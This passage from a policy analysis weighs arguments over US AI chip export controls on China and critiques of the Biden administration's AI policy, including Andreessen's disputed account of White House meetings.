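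The Brookings commentary makes the most careful case for loosening the chip controls. It starts from a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". If superintelligence is close and requires the best chips, delaying China by a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. But Brookings argues that progress has slowed, that the leading models are becoming hard to tell apart, and that future gains will come from useful applications. On that view, the controls shut American companies out of the largest chip market for very little benefit.

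The argument is only as strong as its premise that progress is slowing, which looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in February because the leading models have kept improving quickly. Superintelligence is also the argument's main justification for strict controls, whereas Buchanan defends the controls without relying on it.

A plateau might not favour Chinese access to chips in the way Brookings suggests. If the contest shifts from building the best model to getting the world to use one's products, each country will need many chips to run them. Sullivan's worry about Chinese data centres abroad would then matter more.

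Brookings has better evidence that the controls were losing their effect. The Chinese company Zhipu had used only Chinese chips to build GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American systems. Rhodium goes further, saying that Biden's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. If China can soon make good enough chips itself, Washington gives up sales for a short delay. Sullivan answers that China had decided to end its dependence on American chips long before 2022. The speaker at CFR's briefing said China didn't plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for another two years. Those two years matter more if Buchanan's forecast of AGI is right than if Marcus is right.

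Other views fall in between. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* concluded that controls had undoubtedly helped American AI, but that even the worst outcome of the H200 decision would not be catastrophic. It cited Thompson's view that the sales had historical precedent. He has a point, since the H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, and officials had accepted a gap of that size until Sullivan's 2022 speech. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* proposes keeping controls, but restricting a narrower set of technologies and updating the thresholds regularly. Biden's officials could accept much of that, given their own regrets about thresholds.

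Even defenders of the US lead have not settled what it is for. In March 2025 Buchanan told Klein that the United States should ideally use it to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China, instead of rushing ahead. By late 2025 his main emphasis was on getting the military and intelligence agencies to use AI. The two aims are compatible, but they compete for the time the lead provides. The Trump administration inherited a lead in computing power but was not bound to either aim.

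### Critics who thought the administration went too far

Klein complained that the administration had done too little, while Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who became an adviser to Trump, says its plans were frighteningly ambitious. In a recording that Klein played to Buchanan, Andreessen describes going to Washington in May 2024 with his business partner, Ben Horowitz, and meeting "very senior people" in the White House. He says these people told them that in a second Biden term two or three large companies would control AI under direct government regulation. He says they were also told that there would be no start-ups and that people would no longer release code on the internet.

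Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and competition. Asked whether Andreessen's description fitted that conversation, he did not directly say yes or no, but described the administration's record. He said the executive order had a long section on competition, and the rules for government purchases of AI encouraged agencies to buy from a wide range of suppliers. He acknowledged that rising computing costs favour large companies, but said the administration had in many ways pushed against this.

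The published documents support Buchanan's account. The administration invited public comments on open-weight models and concluded in a report in about July 2024, about two months after Andreessen's meetings, that there wasn't yet enough evidence to justify restricting them. It would have been odd to issue that report if senior officials had already decided to stop people from publishing AI code.

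However, Andreessen was describing plans for a second term, and documents published during the first can't prove that no one discussed them. Officials may have said something milder, such as that the most powerful models might eventually need close supervision. Klein had heard a similar view from people concerned about safety, though not necessarily from the administration, and an investor in start-ups could easily have heard it as a threat to his business. Andreessen also had a financial interest in opposing regulation, and he told the story to explain why he had turned against the administration. Without notes from the meetings or another participant's account, his version is weak evidence of what the White House intended, though it is somewhat better evidence that the conversation went badly.

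Pirate Wires mocks Biden's approach as "cautious about cautiously proceeding with caution" and says the White House was "perpetually of two minds" about the AI industry. It also argues that the first Trump administration began national AI policy and that Biden's team got the credit because ChatGPT appeared during his term.

Biden's team did not start from nothing, as Sullivan acknowledges about chips. The charge that its priorities were divided is accurate, since Reed said he lost sleep over both present and catastrophic harms, and Buchanan wanted both to lead in AI and to make it safe. But divided priorities are a fault only if the administration failed to choose between them when they conflicted.

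The Biden administration did decide not to restrict developers of open-weight models. Its caution produced many reports, meetings and voluntary promises, but very few rules that could have slowed an American company. Pirate Wires and Klein can both be partly right, because officials talked about AI with great caution but regulated it lightly.
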